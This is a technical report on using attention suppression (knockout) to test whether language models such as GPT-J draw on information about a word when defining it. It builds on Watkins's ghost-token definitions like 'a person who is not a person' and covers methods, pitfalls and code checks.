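# Suppressing attention to test how language models define words

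## The definition prompt and the proposed test

Attention suppression tests which parts of a text a language model uses to predict the next word. An experimenter blocks the model's access to one word, then compares the new prediction with the original. Researchers have used the technique mostly to study copying and factual recall, where a model completes a sentence about a person or place, but it could also be used to study definitions. *Mapping the semantic void* (Matthew Watkins, 2023) reports that GPT-J, an open model that the research group EleutherAI released in 2021, defines "hatred" as "a strong feeling of dislike or hostility". Given an input that corresponds to no word, the model produces "a person who is not a member of a group". The first output looks like knowledge of a word, while the second looks generic enough to pass as a definition of many words. But the wording alone doesn't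 show whether the model has information about a word, because a model may have plenty and still define the word vaguely, or may produce a decent definition by chance.

In April 2024 Wuschel Schulz, a commenter on the web forum LessWrong, proposed a suppression test to investigate why models given meaningless input sometimes write self-contradictory definitions, such as "a person who is not a person". Schulz had a guess about the cause, and anyone with access to an open model can check the predictions that follow from it. Searches have found no published run of the test, so most of the relevant evidence comes from factual recall and copying, and it may or may not apply to definitions.

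### How information moves through a model

Language models work on tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. GPT-J uses 50,257 of them. Given a string of tokens, the model computes the probability that each token in the vocabulary comes next. A simple procedure then chooses one, adds it to the string and runs the model again. Greedy sampling always chooses the most probable token, while sampling at a higher "temperature" gives less probable tokens a better chance. A base model has learned only to continue text in this way, with no later training in answering questions or following instructions.

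Each token has an embedding, a fixed list of numbers (4,096 in GPT-J) that represents it at the start of the computation. In Quanta Magazine, Ellie Pavlick, a computer scientist at Brown University and Google DeepMind, compared the basic idea to a game of Twenty Questions in which each number scores a word on some feature. In the magazine's example, "dog" would score high on "furry" and low on "metallic". In a real model, nobody picks the features. The embeddings start out random, and training gradually adjusts them.

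The computation then passes through a stack of layers, 28 in GPT-J. At every position in the prompt, the model keeps a running vector called the residual stream, which begins as the embedding of that position's token. Each layer adds the outputs of two components to this vector. A small feed-forward network, the multi-layer perceptron (MLP), takes its input from that position alone, while attention also takes input from other positions. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into probabilities for the next token.

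Attention happens in many parallel units called heads. In each head, position $i$ produces a query vector $q_i$, and every position $j$ up to and including $i$ produces a key vector $k_j$ and a value vector $v_j$. The head scores each pair, turns the scores into weights by the softmax function, and delivers a weighted sum of the values:

$$s_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}}, \qquad a_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_{m \le i} e^{s_{im}}}, \qquad \text{output}_i = \sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\, v_j$$

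Here $d$ is the dimension of the query and key vectors. Position $i$ is the reader, position $j$ is the source, and the link between them in one head of one layer is an attention edge. Information moves only from earlier positions to later ones. Each reader's weights add up to one.

Attention is the only step that moves information from one position to another. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026), a study of hidden phrases that switch the language of a model's output, notes that with all attention to the trigger phrase blocked, the MLPs would have to carry its information to the last position, which they cannot do. The method relies on this. Suppose the prompt asks for a definition of "hatred" and ends with an opening quotation mark. The model predicts the first word of the definition at the quotation mark, whose embedding contains no information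 about hatred. Whatever the model has learned about the word must reach that position through attention, either directly or through the positions in between.

*Word Meanings in Transformer Language Models* (2025) sets out two possibilities for how much of that knowledge is in the embedding to begin with. Embeddings may be rich in meaning, much of which survives into the later layers, or they may be little more than placeholders, with the meaning added during the computation. Either way, a vector that belongs to no token is a poor starting point, because training gave it no meaning of its own and, if embeddings are placeholders, never taught the model to link it to anything.

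### Watkins's prompt and survey

Watkins found such vectors while studying spelling. He had identified directions in GPT-J's embedding space that encode a token's first letter, and he was subtracting the "first letter H" direction from the embedding of "hatred" to see whether the model could still define the word. It could after small subtractions. At twenty times the basic step, the definition became circular ("a feeling of hatred or hatred of someone or something"), and at forty times it became "a person who is not a member of a particular group". Pushing embeddings in random directions had the same effect, so spelling was not the cause. The effect seemed to depend on the vector's distance from the centroid, the average of all the token embeddings.

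He then replaced the real words with randomly chosen vectors. He called these vectors "nokens", a term from another LessWrong user, Hoagy, and in *Mapping the semantic void III* he also called them "ghost tokens". A ghost token takes the place of a token's embedding but doesn't belong to any token in the vocabulary. In the 2023 work, he sampled 100 of them at each of 112 distances from the centroid. He used only GPT-J, with a prompt that ended in "is" and an opening quotation mark.

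In April 2024 Watkins extended the work to other models. The prompt in *What's up with all the non-Mormons?* (2024) reads:

A typical definition of '...' would be '

The ghost token goes where the dots are. Below, "defined word" means whatever fills this slot, including a ghost token. The survey covered sixteen base models: GPT-2-small, GPT-2-xl, GPT-J, seven sizes of Pythia (70 million to 12 billion parameters), four versions of OpenLLaMa, Mistral 7b and StableLM 3b. For each model, Watkins sampled 50 random points at each of a range of distances from the centroid. The post lists seventeen distances for GPT-J, from 0.01 to 10,000, but its appendix gives fifteen, so the total is between 750 and 850 definitions per model. He adjusted the range for models whose embeddings lie at unusual distances. Real tokens cluster tightly around a distance of 1 from the centroid in GPT-J, 0.17 in Mistral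 7b and 3.4 in GPT-2-small.

Most of the output was bland text about people who are or are not members of groups. A smaller share was contradictory definitions. Under the heading "an X that isn't an X", the post lists one example from each of thirteen of the sixteen models, with none from Pythia 70m, Pythia 6.9b or Mistral 7b. The table shows each example beside the average distance of that model's real tokens, which the post gives in a footnote.

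| Model | Definition | Distance of the ghost token | Average distance of real tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2-small | a person who is not a person | 10 | 3.39 |
| GPT-2-xl | a thing that is not a thing | 2 | 1.84 |
| GPT-J | a period of time that is not a period of time | 115.58 | 1.00 |
| Pythia 160m | a word that is not a word | 1 | 0.79 |
| Pythia 410m | a man who is not a man | 1 | 0.79 |
| Pythia 1b | a piece of music that is not a piece of music | 0.1 | 1.05 |
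| Pythia 2.8b | a thing that is not a thing | 0.1 | 0.99 |
| Pythia 12b | a person who is not a person | 100 | 1.29 |
| OpenLLaMa 3b | a person who is not a person | 5,000 | 1.25 |
| OpenLLaMa 3b-v2 | a person who is not a person (twice, joined by "or") | 10,000 | 0.88 |
| OpenLLaMa 7b | a thing that is not a thing | 1.25 | 1.34 |
| OpenLLaMa 7b-v2 | a thing that is not a thing | 50 | 0.96 |
| StableLM 3b | a word that is not a word | 0.1 | 0.34 |

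These are selected examples, and Watkins gives no counts, so the post does not show how often contradictions occur. The exact template does not seem to be essential, since GPT-J also wrote "a thing that is not a thing" in the 2023 work, after a prompt that began "According to the dictionary". Pythia 2.8b writes the same phrase with the centroid itself in the slot and greedy sampling. This case would make a convenient starting point for an experiment because it involves no random choice.

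### Schulz's explanation

Watkins found it odd that a model predicting plausible definitions would regularly predict an impossible one. He suggested, in what he called flimsy speculation, that models might treat some ghost tokens as something like an empty string, which is arguably a word that isn't a word. In a comment under the post, Schulz gave a more mechanical explanation, in which the contradiction has no meaning.

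On this account, the model begins with a stock frame for definitions, "a [generic object] that is not [condition]". Many real definitions have this form, so it is a safe continuation whatever the defined word is. The model then fills the first gap with a common general noun such as "person" or "thing", here called the category noun. Neither step requires information about the defined word. The condition in the second gap narrows the category noun, as "soldier" does in "a person who is not a soldier", so a good choice depends on the defined word. At this point, some attention head that normally retrieves a candidate attends to the defined word. A ghost token gives it nothing to retrieve, so the head adds nothing to the residual stream.

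The model must still produce a next word, so it falls back on weaker tendencies that information about the word would ordinarily override. Schulz considers word repetition the most likely of these, because transformers learn it very early and often overdo it. The category noun has just appeared and fits the grammar after "not a", so the model repeats it.

"Adds nothing" needs a slightly loose reading, because a head's attention weights always sum to one and it must take values from somewhere. Schulz's description fits if the weight goes to positions whose values contribute very little, or if the ghost token's contribution favours no noun over any other.

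In a comment on Watkins's *Mapping the semantic void II* (2024), Jacob Drori suggests how the fetching might work and how it might fail. He supposes that in an early head, the position of the defined word attends to the word "definition" in the prompt and acquires a mark identifying it as the token being defined. In a later head, the final position attends to the marked position and copies the information there. If the embedding in the slot is very large, the mark is relatively small, and it shrinks almost to zero when each layer rescales its input to a standard size. The later head then has no marked position to copy from. Drori had not checked any of this and said the details might be entirely wrong.

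Both accounts lead to the same empty result, but in Drori's the search misses the defined word, while in Schulz's it reaches the word and retrieves nothing useful. Drori's account depends on the size of the vector, yet the contradictory outputs are not confined to vectors of abnormal size. The OpenLLaMa 7b example came from a ghost token at distance 1.25 from the centroid, where the real tokens average 1.34 with a standard deviation of 0.10. The GPT-2-xl example was at distance 2, against an average of 1.84 and a standard deviation of 0.20, so both are within one standard deviation of the average. Distance from the centroid is not quite the same as size, but at least in these two cases the squeezing-out of the mark seems an unlikely cause. Watkins had a further reason to doubt it, since an empty pair of quotation marks, with no artificial vector involved, draws similar definitions. Schulz's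 account is consistent with these cases because it requires only that the model has stored nothing about the vector.

### The three predictions

Schulz drew three predictions from his explanation. The first applies when the model has written "a person who is not a" and is about to produce the condition. He wrote that if attention from this position to the word "person" is suppressed, the model will give a reasonable condition. If the second "person" is a copy of the first, the copying should stop when the model can no longer attend to the first from this position.

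The second and third predictions concern the layer at which the model settles on a noun. They use the logit lens, which converts the residual stream after a middle layer into token probabilities as though that layer were the last. Applying it to each layer shows where a given token becomes the most probable. Schulz expected the repeated noun to become the most probable token at a relatively early layer, consistent with a simple habit that no later layer overrides. With a normal word in the slot, he expected the model to settle on the noun at a later layer.

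The third prediction is hard to test as written because a model that works properly will seldom repeat the category noun when the slot holds a normal word, so there may be no repeated noun to time. Schulz may have meant the first appearance of the category noun, or he may have meant whatever token fills the final gap, which the model could produce only after information arrived from the defined word. An experimenter would need to choose one reading before collecting data, because the two require measurements at different positions.

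Another LessWrong user, eggsyntax, asked what counted as "a reasonable condition". Schulz replied that "a Person, who is not a Librarian" would be reasonable, because some people are librarians and some are not. He did not expect to see "a Person, who is not a Person", which is contradictory, or "a Person, who is not a and", which is ungrammatical. His standard is therefore only that the condition be grammatical and divide the category into those who meet it and those who do not. It does not require the condition to suit the defined word, and it could not do so for a ghost token, which has no correct definition.

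Schulz said that if blocking attention to the first "person" did not stop the model from writing "a person who is not a person", the model must have derived that definition from the synthetic token alone. It would then "really believe" the definition, in his words. This inference assumes that the first "person" could influence the second only through the blocked attention edge.

Eggsyntax then proposed a case with a real word, using the prompt "A typical definition of 'goy' would be: a person who is not a". Eggsyntax expected the natural continuation, "Jew", to appear whether or not the experimenter suppressed attention to "person", because the condition comes from the word being defined. The thread ends with eggsyntax asking whether this captured Schulz's idea. The example illustrates the idea well, but it has a flaw as a test item beyond the slanginess that eggsyntax admitted. "A person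 who is not a Jew" is also one of the definitions that Watkins collected from ghost tokens, in OpenLLaMa 7b and OpenLLaMa 3b-v2 among others, so a model could produce "Jew" without any information about "goy". A word whose condition never appears among the ghost-token definitions would make a better item.

### Two different cuts

Schulz's intervention, the noun cut, blocks attention to the category noun only at the position that predicts the condition. The model can still attend to the defined word. The cut tests whether the model repeats "person" because it can attend to "person" a few tokens back.

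Whether a model uses its knowledge of a word when defining it is a different question. Testing this requires a different intervention, the word cut, which suppresses attention to the defined word itself. Schulz did not propose it. In his experiment, the ghost token already has a similar effect, since it removes the information by putting an empty vector in the word's slot. The word cut can leave a real word in the prompt and stop later positions from attending to it.

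With "goy" in the slot, "Jew" should remain probable under the noun cut, because the model can still attend to "goy". Under the word cut, "Jew" should lose probability, except for whatever share comes from the phrase "a person who is not a" alone. With a ghost token in the slot, Schulz's account implies that the noun cut removes the contradiction and that the word cut changes little, since later positions were already getting no information from the slot. Both cuts are needed, because a model might stop repeating "person" under the noun cut and write "librarian" instead, which would not show whether it has any information about the word it is defining.

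An intervention similar to the word cut is well studied in factual recall. *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (2023) blocks attention from the last position to the subject of a factual sentence in GPT-2 and GPT-J. Doing this in the middle-to-upper layers lowered the probability of the model's prediction by up to 60%. GPT-J is also one of Watkins's sixteen models, so the same intervention is feasible on his prompt. The effect may differ in size, however, because a factual question of this kind usually has one right answer, whereas a definition can begin in many acceptable ways.

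The closest recent work is *Deneb-Vritra* (2026), which examines how models link names to descriptions. It blocks ten kinds of attention edge, either in windows of four consecutive layers or in all layers at once. One kind runs from a name to its own description, and blocking it tests whether the model binds the two. The prompt in that study already contains the description, whereas in the definition test the model has to write the description, with the defined word as its only specific clue.

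## How attention to a position is suppressed

GPT-style models already contain the mechanism that attention suppression uses. Their heads must give no weight to later positions, and a mask ensures this. The mask is a table with one number for each pair of positions, and each head adds these numbers to its scores before the softmax:

$$a_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij} + M_{ij}}}{\sum_{m} e^{s_{im} + M_{im}}}, \qquad M_{ij} = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } j \le i \\ -\infty & \text{if } j > i \end{cases}$$

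An entry of 0 leaves the score as it was. An entry of minus infinity makes the exponential zero, so the source gets a weight of exactly zero. To cut an attention edge, an experimenter replaces one of the zeros in the table with minus infinity. For reader $r$ and source $c$, in head $h$ of layer $\ell$, the change is:

$$M^{(\ell,h)}_{rc} = -\infty$$

*Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* proposed this method, called attention knockout. It leaves the prompt and the model's parameters unchanged, and the source position still computes its state in every layer. The reading position only loses direct access to that state in the head and layer where attention is suppressed.

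Papers use conflicting names for the two ends of an edge. In *Dissecting Recall*, the "source" is the position that receives the information. *Direct or Mediated?* (2026), a study of models that take audio input, calls that position the "target" and calls the position that supplies the information the "source". This report uses the terms in the second way.

### Which edges to cut

An experimenter has to choose the readers, sources, heads and layers. The noun cut has one reader, the last token of "a person who is not a". The word cut can reasonably be narrow or wide. A narrow cut stops only the last position of the prompt from attending to the word, so the tokens in between can still attend to it and pass on what they receive. A wide cut blocks those tokens too.

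*Ask Twice, Look Twice* (2026) tried both versions on models that answer questions about images, blocking attention to the question. The wide cut gave less clean results, and the paper uses it only as supporting evidence. Under the narrow cut, the models still answered "yes" or "no" because they could attend to the instruction to do so, but the cut changed which answer they gave. Something similar should happen with a definition prompt, where the model can still attend to "A typical definition of" and so should write something in the form of a definition.

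Most experimenters cut all the heads in a layer, but Floro and Benedetto (2026), in *Cultural Binding Heads in Language Models*, targeted only the heads that link a cultural item, such as the Holi festival, to the matching identity. They found two or three such heads per model. Cutting the edges from the identity to the item in those heads weakened the link by 9% to 23% across eight models.

Other behaviour depends on many heads. *Deneb-Vritra* tested a model that chooses among answer options, each with a name and a description. After the researchers moved the names onto the wrong descriptions, the model still followed the name on 66.9% of the questions. Switching off any single head lowered that figure by at most 8.8 percentage points. Nobody has identified the heads that matter for definitions, so suppressing attention in every head is the safer start.

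In the same experiment, cutting the edges to the name in a single layer lowered the figure by at most 41.2 points. Cutting them in a window of four layers lowered it by up to 51.9 points, and cutting them in all 28 layers brought it below 6%. The number of layers matters because a position that misses information in one layer can often get it in the next.

Most studies cut attention to the position in a window of neighbouring layers and move the window through the model to find the depth at which the information arrives. *Dissecting Recall* used windows of nine layers in GPT-2 and five in GPT-J. *A Systematic Study of Small Language Models on Abstract Reasoning Tasks* (2026) also used five, while *Instruction Anchor* (2026) used three and reports that the results held for other window sizes. *VLA-Trace* (2026), a study of models that control robots, uses windows and also cuts attention in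 every layer, which tests whether the model needs that attention at all.

### What happens to the other weights

Each reader's weights add up to one, so blocking a source redistributes its weight among the remaining sources in proportion to their existing weights. Suppose the prompt ends in "a person who is not a" and a head at the last position has the invented weights in the first column below.

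| Source | Intact | Word cut | Word at half strength | Noun cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First token | 0.50 | 0.588 | 0.541 | 0.714 |
| Category noun | 0.30 | 0.353 | 0.324 | 0 |
| Defined word | 0.15 | 0 | 0.081 | 0.214 |
| All others | 0.05 | 0.059 | 0.054 | 0.071 |

After the word is cut, the remaining weights sum to 0.85, so each is divided by 0.85. Attention to the category noun, "person", rises from 0.30 to 0.353, an increase of about 18%. If the model then repeats "person", the cause may be the missing information about the defined word or, in part, the extra attention to "person".

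The noun cut has the opposite side effect, raising attention to the defined word from 0.15 to 0.214, a 43% increase. If the slot holds a real word, this increase could partly explain a better condition after the noun cut, but a ghost token should leave little for the extra attention to retrieve.

The large weight on the first token is realistic. Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Language Models Process Negation*, measured attention from the last token of prompts such as "An animal that is not an amphibian is a". In six open models, the first token and the last token itself together received 63.9% to 79.5% of this attention, averaged over all heads and layers. Heads with nothing to retrieve often attend to the first token, which usually contains little information. In such heads, most of the weight freed by a cut also goes to the first token, so the category noun gains little in absolute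 terms.

A partial cut keeps a fraction $\lambda$ of the source's strength. He, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Suppressing Pressure, Amplifying Evidence*, use partial cuts to make models less likely to give in to a user's unsupported claims. They add $\log \lambda$ to the source's score, which multiplies its exponential by $\lambda$. If $s$ is the source's original weight, $v$ its value vector and $o$ the head's original output, the output changes by:

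$$o' - o = \frac{(1-\lambda)\,s\,(o - v)}{1 - (1-\lambda)\,s}$$

Setting $\lambda = 0$ blocks the source completely, and the change in the head's output becomes $\frac{s}{1-s}(o - v)$. The output moves away from the blocked source's value by an amount that depends heavily on the original weight $s$. The factor $\frac{s}{1-s}$ is 0.18 for a weight of 0.15 and 9 for a weight of 0.9. At a weight of 0.9, blocking the source makes every other weight grow tenfold, so the output comes entirely from sources that originally had little weight, which may put the model in an unnatural state.

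### Other ways to hide a word

Attention knockout is one of several ways to withhold a word from a model. These methods differ in what they remove.

| Method | What it removes | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Minus infinity before the softmax | The chosen readers' direct access to the source | Larger weights on the other sources |
| Zero weight after the softmax, without rescaling | The same access | The other weights at their original size, with a total below one |
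| Zero value vector | The source's contribution to every reader in that head and layer | The source's weight, which now delivers nothing |
| Score multiplied by a factor | An amount that depends on the score | Some attention, possibly more than before |
| Log of a factor added to the score | A set fraction of the source's strength | The rest of its strength |
| Average state in place of the source's | Whatever distinguishes this word from others | Whatever words in that slot have in common |
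| Another word's state in place of the source's | Information about this word | Information about the other word |
| Noise added to the embedding | Some or all of the information, for all readers | The slot and whatever survives the noise |
| Token deleted from the text | The word and its position | A shorter and different prompt |

Setting the weight to zero after the softmax avoids the side effect on the category noun. In the invented example, the noun keeps its weight of 0.30 and the total falls to 0.85. For a single head, the output points in the same direction as under attention knockout, but knockout makes it longer by a factor of $\frac{1}{1-s}$, here 1.18. The difference matters more when a layer combines many heads, because each has its own factor. Running both versions would help show whether rescaling causes the repetition. If "person" becomes more probable only under knockout,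 the extra attention is the likely cause.

Setting the source's value vector to zero has the same effect on a single reader, since a weight of 0.15 on a vector of zeros adds nothing. But all readers in a head share that vector, so zeroing it affects them all. The method therefore suits a wide word cut but not the noun cut.

The effect of multiplying the score is less predictable. Deiseroth, Deb and colleagues (2023) use this method in *AtMan* to rank the words of a prompt by their influence. They multiply all scores for one token by 0.1, in every head and layer, and measure how much worse the model predicts the expected continuation. For the prompt "Ben likes to eat burgers and", followed by "fries", suppressing "burgers" worsened the prediction most. On a question-answering benchmark with GPT-J, *AtMan* located the relevant passages slightly better than the best competing method, with an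 average precision of 73.7 against 72.7.

A score of zero doesn't mean zero attention. *Transformer Normalisation Layers and the Independence of Semantic Subspaces* (2024) proves that adding the same constant to every score leaves the weights unchanged, so only the differences between scores matter. Multiplying a single score changes those differences by an amount that depends on the constant. Suppose the scores in the invented example are the natural logarithms of the weights. The defined word then has a score of −1.90, and multiplying it by 0.1 gives −0.19, which raises the word's weight from 0.15 to 0.49. Adding 5 to every score first leaves the original weights the same, but multiplying the word's score by 0.1 then lowers its weight to 0.011.

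Deiseroth and colleagues discuss this in an appendix and suggest adding the logarithm of the factor instead, as He and colleagues later did. They found the addition more natural in principle, but it didn't give the best results with their image method, which suppresses groups of similar image patches together. Complete masking also did worse than mild suppression on their image benchmark. This is weak evidence against complete masking in the definition test, where the experimenter wants to know whether the model needs one particular word.

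Floro and Benedetto grade their cut in another way. They compute a head's output with and without the cut and mix the two:

$$o_{\text{scaled}} = o_{\text{cut}} + \alpha\,(o_{\text{intact}} - o_{\text{cut}})$$

Setting $\alpha$ to 0 removes the edge's contribution completely, 1 leaves the head intact, and larger values exaggerate the contribution. In four of the eight models tested, the link between identity and item grew steadily with $\alpha$. In both versions of Llama, it fell sharply at the highest value. A definition test could use the same scale to see whether the definition worsens gradually or fails abruptly as the defined word's contribution shrinks.

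Replacing the word's state with an average over many real words in the same slot preserves some information that a cut removes, namely that a word is there and that the prompt asks for its definition. Watkins's centroid is a similar stand-in, but it averages embeddings rather than middle-layer states.

Substituting another word's state allows a more specific prediction. If the state of "piano" replaces that of "hatred" and the model describes an instrument, the information in that state evidently shapes the definition. The layer at which the state is replaced matters, because later positions may already have received the information they use. *Deneb-Vritra* copied the states of correctly placed names into a run with misplaced names. On one set of questions, this restored 93% of the correct option's lead at layer 12 but only 17% at layer 20.

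Noise changes a word's embedding before the first layer, so every later computation uses the damaged version. Watkins's random displacements of the "hatred" embedding are an example. *Dissecting Recall* contrasts attention knockout, which shows where information travels, with causal tracing, which shows where it is located. Causal tracing damages the input and then restores individual internal states to see which ones bring back the original prediction.

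Deleting the word needs no access to the model's internals, but it shifts all later tokens to earlier positions and leaves an empty pair of quotation marks, which has its own effect. In *Deneb-Vritra*, deletion and knockout gave similar results. Deleting every description lowered one model's accuracy by 2.6 points, and blocking attention from the answer positions to the descriptions in all layers lowered it by 1.9 points on a smaller sample. The two methods might agree less well in a definition prompt, where the word is the only specific clue.

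One recent variant, from Zhou and colleagues, changes most of a reading position's attention weights at once by letting it attend only to the first token and itself. Applying this from a well-chosen layer through the last layer raised Llama 3.1's accuracy on negated prompts from 50.5% to 67.8%, so blocking most attention does not necessarily ruin the prediction. In a definition prompt, however, it would hide the template as well as the word being defined.

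Timkey and Linzen (2026), in *Do Syntax Heads Influence Model Behavior?*, use a mask to force chosen heads to attend to a single token, the opposite of suppression. They made four heads in GPT-2 small attend from the verb to a noun that was not its subject. On a scale where 1 means that the next word fits the true subject and 0 that it fits the other noun, the average score fell only from 0.94 to 0.72. The same mask could force heads to attend to the defined word, to test what that word contributes when those heads attend to nothing else.

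### The procedure for a definition prompt

The pseudocode below runs a word cut on Watkins's prompt. It compares the next-token probabilities with and without the cut, then lets the model write a whole definition with the cut in place.

```
before = "A typical definition of '"
word   = "hatred"
after  = "' would be '"

tokens, character_spans = tokenize(before + word + after)
prompt_end = last position in tokens
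sources    = positions whose characters overlap the word
layers     = all layers, or a window of neighbouring layers
heads      = all heads

function readers(tokens):
    narrow cut: return every position from prompt_end onward
    wide cut:   return every position after the last source

function cut(scores, layer, tokens):        # scores[head, reader, source]
    if layer is in layers:
        for each h in heads, r in readers(tokens), c in sources:
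            scores[h, r, c] = -infinity
    return scores                           # the softmax comes next

p_intact = run(tokens)                      # next-token probabilities
p_cut    = run(tokens, edit_scores = cut)
save p_intact and p_cut

repeat until a closing quotation mark or 30 new tokens:
    p = run(tokens, edit_scores = cut, reuse_stored_keys_and_values = no)
    add the most probable token to tokens
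```

For the noun cut, the experimenter adds "a person who is not a" to the end of the prompt, makes "person" the source, and uses the narrow set of readers. Supplying these words is simpler than waiting for the model to write them, and it keeps the wording the same for every defined word.

*Direct or Mediated?* recommends using mainly examples that the intact model gets right, because the effect of a cut is hard to interpret when the answer was already wrong. *Dissecting Recall* followed the same rule, which left 1,199 factual prompts for GPT-J. For the word cut, the rule means choosing words that the intact model defines well, and it cannot apply to ghost tokens.

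Several libraries make the intervention easier. TransformerLens' *The Hook System* describes named points in a model where a user's function can inspect or change the computation without altering the model's code. easyroutine's *Hooks* includes a function that removes chosen tokens from the attention mask but preserves each token's attention to itself. Penzai acts after the softmax and redirects a whole head's attention, fully or partly, to the first token, which is too broad for blocking attention from one token to another. For models outside such libraries, *From Drop-off to Recovery* (2026) attaches functions to each layer's attention module that set the chosen scores to minus infinity.

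Some newer models mix ordinary attention with linear attention, which has no softmax over individual sources. In linear attention, each token writes to a running memory that later tokens read from. He et al. suppress a token in these layers by reducing how much it writes. This hides the token from all later positions at once, so the method cannot reproduce the noun cut. None of Watkins's sixteen models uses linear attention.

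### Words of several tokens

A rare word may occupy several tokens, and even a common word can split after an opening quotation mark. GPT-J also tokenizes a word differently when a space precedes it. Searching for the word's usual token can therefore miss it, and searching for its text can find the wrong occurrence. It is safer to record where the word begins and ends in the prompt and select every token that overlaps those characters. If the software adds a start token or padding, all token positions shift.

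When a word spans several tokens, the cut must cover all of them. *Dissecting Recall* found that the last token of a subject usually contains the most information about it, because only that token can attend to all the others. Cutting attention to only the first token would leave the last one available to later positions. Attention between the word's own tokens should stay intact, so that the model can process the word normally before the cut hides it from later positions.

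Replacing one word's state with another's is harder when the two have different numbers of tokens. *Deneb-Vritra* patched only the 86% of names that matched in length. For noise, the simple solution is to corrupt the embeddings of all the word's tokens together, as the crash course *TransformerLens* shows with "The CN Tower".

### Keeping the cut in place during generation

Each new token adds a position that can attend to the defined word. Suppressing attention only from the original last position affects the first token of the definition, but the model can attend to the word again when it generates the second. The suppression must therefore extend to each new position, as it does in the pseudocode.

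The noun cut has the same problem. After "a person who is not a", the model might write "young", and the next position could then attend to "person" and repeat it. In that case, a cut that ends after one token would only delay the repetition while appearing to prevent it.

A less obvious difficulty is that software usually stores the keys and values of earlier positions to avoid computing them again at every step. If an experimenter runs the prompt normally and starts a wide word cut only when generation begins, the tokens after the word have already attended to it, and their stored keys and values may contain information about it. The experimenter must run the prompt again with the cut in place, and can reuse only what that second run stores. A noun cut can reuse what an intact run stored up to the token before the first reader, because the cut is not supposed to affect earlier positions.

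Instead of letting the model generate freely, the experimenter can score a fixed definition, such as "a strong feeling of dislike or hostility". The definition is fed in one token at a time, whatever the model would have chosen, and the log probabilities of the correct tokens are averaged. *A Systematic Study of Small Language Models on Abstract Reasoning Tasks* uses this method, called teacher forcing, for answers of several tokens. It keeps the text identical with and without suppressing attention. But the later words become easy to guess ("hostility" is a natural continuation of "dislike or"), so the early content words provide most of the evidence about the defined word. The study reports the change relative to the score with attention intact, and warns that the same absolute change looks larger on this measure in a more confident model. Comparisons between models should therefore include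 the absolute change.

### Checking the code

A cut with no source positions should leave the model's output unchanged. He et al. designed their method to reduce to the unmodified model in this case. *Deneb-Vritra* compared its modified code with the standard version on 48 questions. The final scores differed by at most 0.00006, and the chosen answers were all the same. The equivalent check for code that copies states between runs is to replace a layer's states with its own, and this also made no difference.

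The attention weights at each reading position should still add up to one after a cut, unless the method omits rescaling by design. However, *Affine-Scaled Attention* (2026) describes model designs in which the weights on actual tokens add up to less than one even without a cut, because an extra term in the softmax denominator takes up part of the total.

A cut can do nothing if its indices are in the wrong order. TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.components.attention* orders the dimensions of its attention tables as batch, head, query position, key position, so the position that reads comes before the position being read. If an experimenter swaps the last two, the code writes minus infinity into cells that the causal mask already blocks. The program runs without an error, the weights add up to one, and the prediction stays the same, which looks like evidence that the prediction doesn't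 depend on the word. An experimenter can check for this mistake by confirming that the chosen weights are zero. In the first layer of the cut, the remaining weights should also keep their original ratios, as 0.588 and 0.353 keep the ratio of 0.50 to 0.30. The ratios may change in later layers because the inputs to those layers have changed.

If a cut leaves a position with nothing to attend to, adding minus infinity to the blocked scores makes the softmax divide zero by zero and return an invalid number. Some programs add a large negative number instead, as *VLA-Trace* does. A fully blocked position may then spread its attention over the forbidden positions and produce a normal-looking result.

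The strictest check uses a wide word cut in every head and layer, so no path leads from the defined word to any later position. Replacing "hatred" with another word of the same number of tokens, or with ghost tokens, should then leave the next-token probabilities unchanged apart from rounding. If they change by more than that, the code has left an edge uncut.

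## How information gets round the cut

When attention from the last position to the defined word is blocked, information about the word can still reach the last position through the tokens in between. In "A typical definition of 'hatred' would be '", those tokens are the quotation mark after "hatred", "would" and "be".

Information can get round the cut more simply if the cut covers only some of the layers. The last position may have attended to the word in a layer before the cut begins, and whatever it received stays in its residual stream.

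Let $R_\ell$ be the set of positions whose state after layer $\ell$ could contain information about the word. At the start, only the word's own position $w$ belongs to the set. Another position joins as soon as it attends, through an uncut edge, to a position that already belongs:

$$R_0 = \{w\}, \qquad R_\ell = R_{\ell-1} \cup \{\, r : \text{an uncut edge in layer } \ell \text{ links reader } r \text{ to a source in } R_{\ell-1} \,\}$$

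Without a cut, every position after the word can receive information about it in layer 1. If an experimenter stops the last position from attending to the word in all 28 layers of GPT-J, the three tokens in between can still receive that information in layer 1, and the last position can get it from them in layer 2.

That cut removes 28 direct edges, one per layer if the separate heads are ignored. It removes none of the two-step routes, in which a token in between attends to the word in one layer and the last position attends to that token in a later layer. Each of the three tokens in between has 378 such routes, one for every pair of layers, which makes 1,134 in total. There are also longer routes, since the tokens in between can attend to one another.

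These numbers count possible routes, and a trained model may not use most of them. Measuring how much information takes each route requires experiments, and the relevant ones come from research on factual recall.

### Blocking the subject of a factual sentence

*Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* took its prompts from COUNTERFACT, a collection of factual statements that each link a subject to an attribute through a relation. In "Beats Music is owned by", the subject is "Beats Music", the other words express the relation, and the attribute is "Apple". The researchers used 1,209 prompts for the 48-layer GPT-2 XL and about as many for GPT-J. For each window of blocked layers, they recorded the relative change in the answer's probability.

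Blocking attention to the subject in the middle-to-upper layers lowered the probability of the answer by up to 60% in relative terms, so a probability of 0.50 could fall to 0.20. Blocking attention to the relation words in earlier layers lowered it by 35% to 45%. The last position therefore seems to receive information about the relation first and about the subject later.

Part of the 60% drop has little to do with the subject. In both models, blocking attention to the first token of a prompt usually lowers the probability substantially, whatever that token is, and in prompts like the one about Beats Music the subject comes first. When the researchers left the first token open, blocking the subject lowered the probability by at most 40%. The drop from blocking the relation words in layers 5 to 20 of GPT-J shrank from about 20% to less than 5%. The first token of Watkins's prompt is "A", which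 a word cut doesn't block, so 40% is the better figure for definitions.

Watkins's prompt also differs in word order. It puts most of the request before the defined word, whereas "Beats Music is owned by" puts all of it after the subject. COUNTERFACT contains prompts of both kinds, including "The headquarter of WWE is in", which puts most of the request before the subject. The subject's information reached the last position in the same range of layers in both groups, so the word order of the definition prompt doesn't prevent the comparison.

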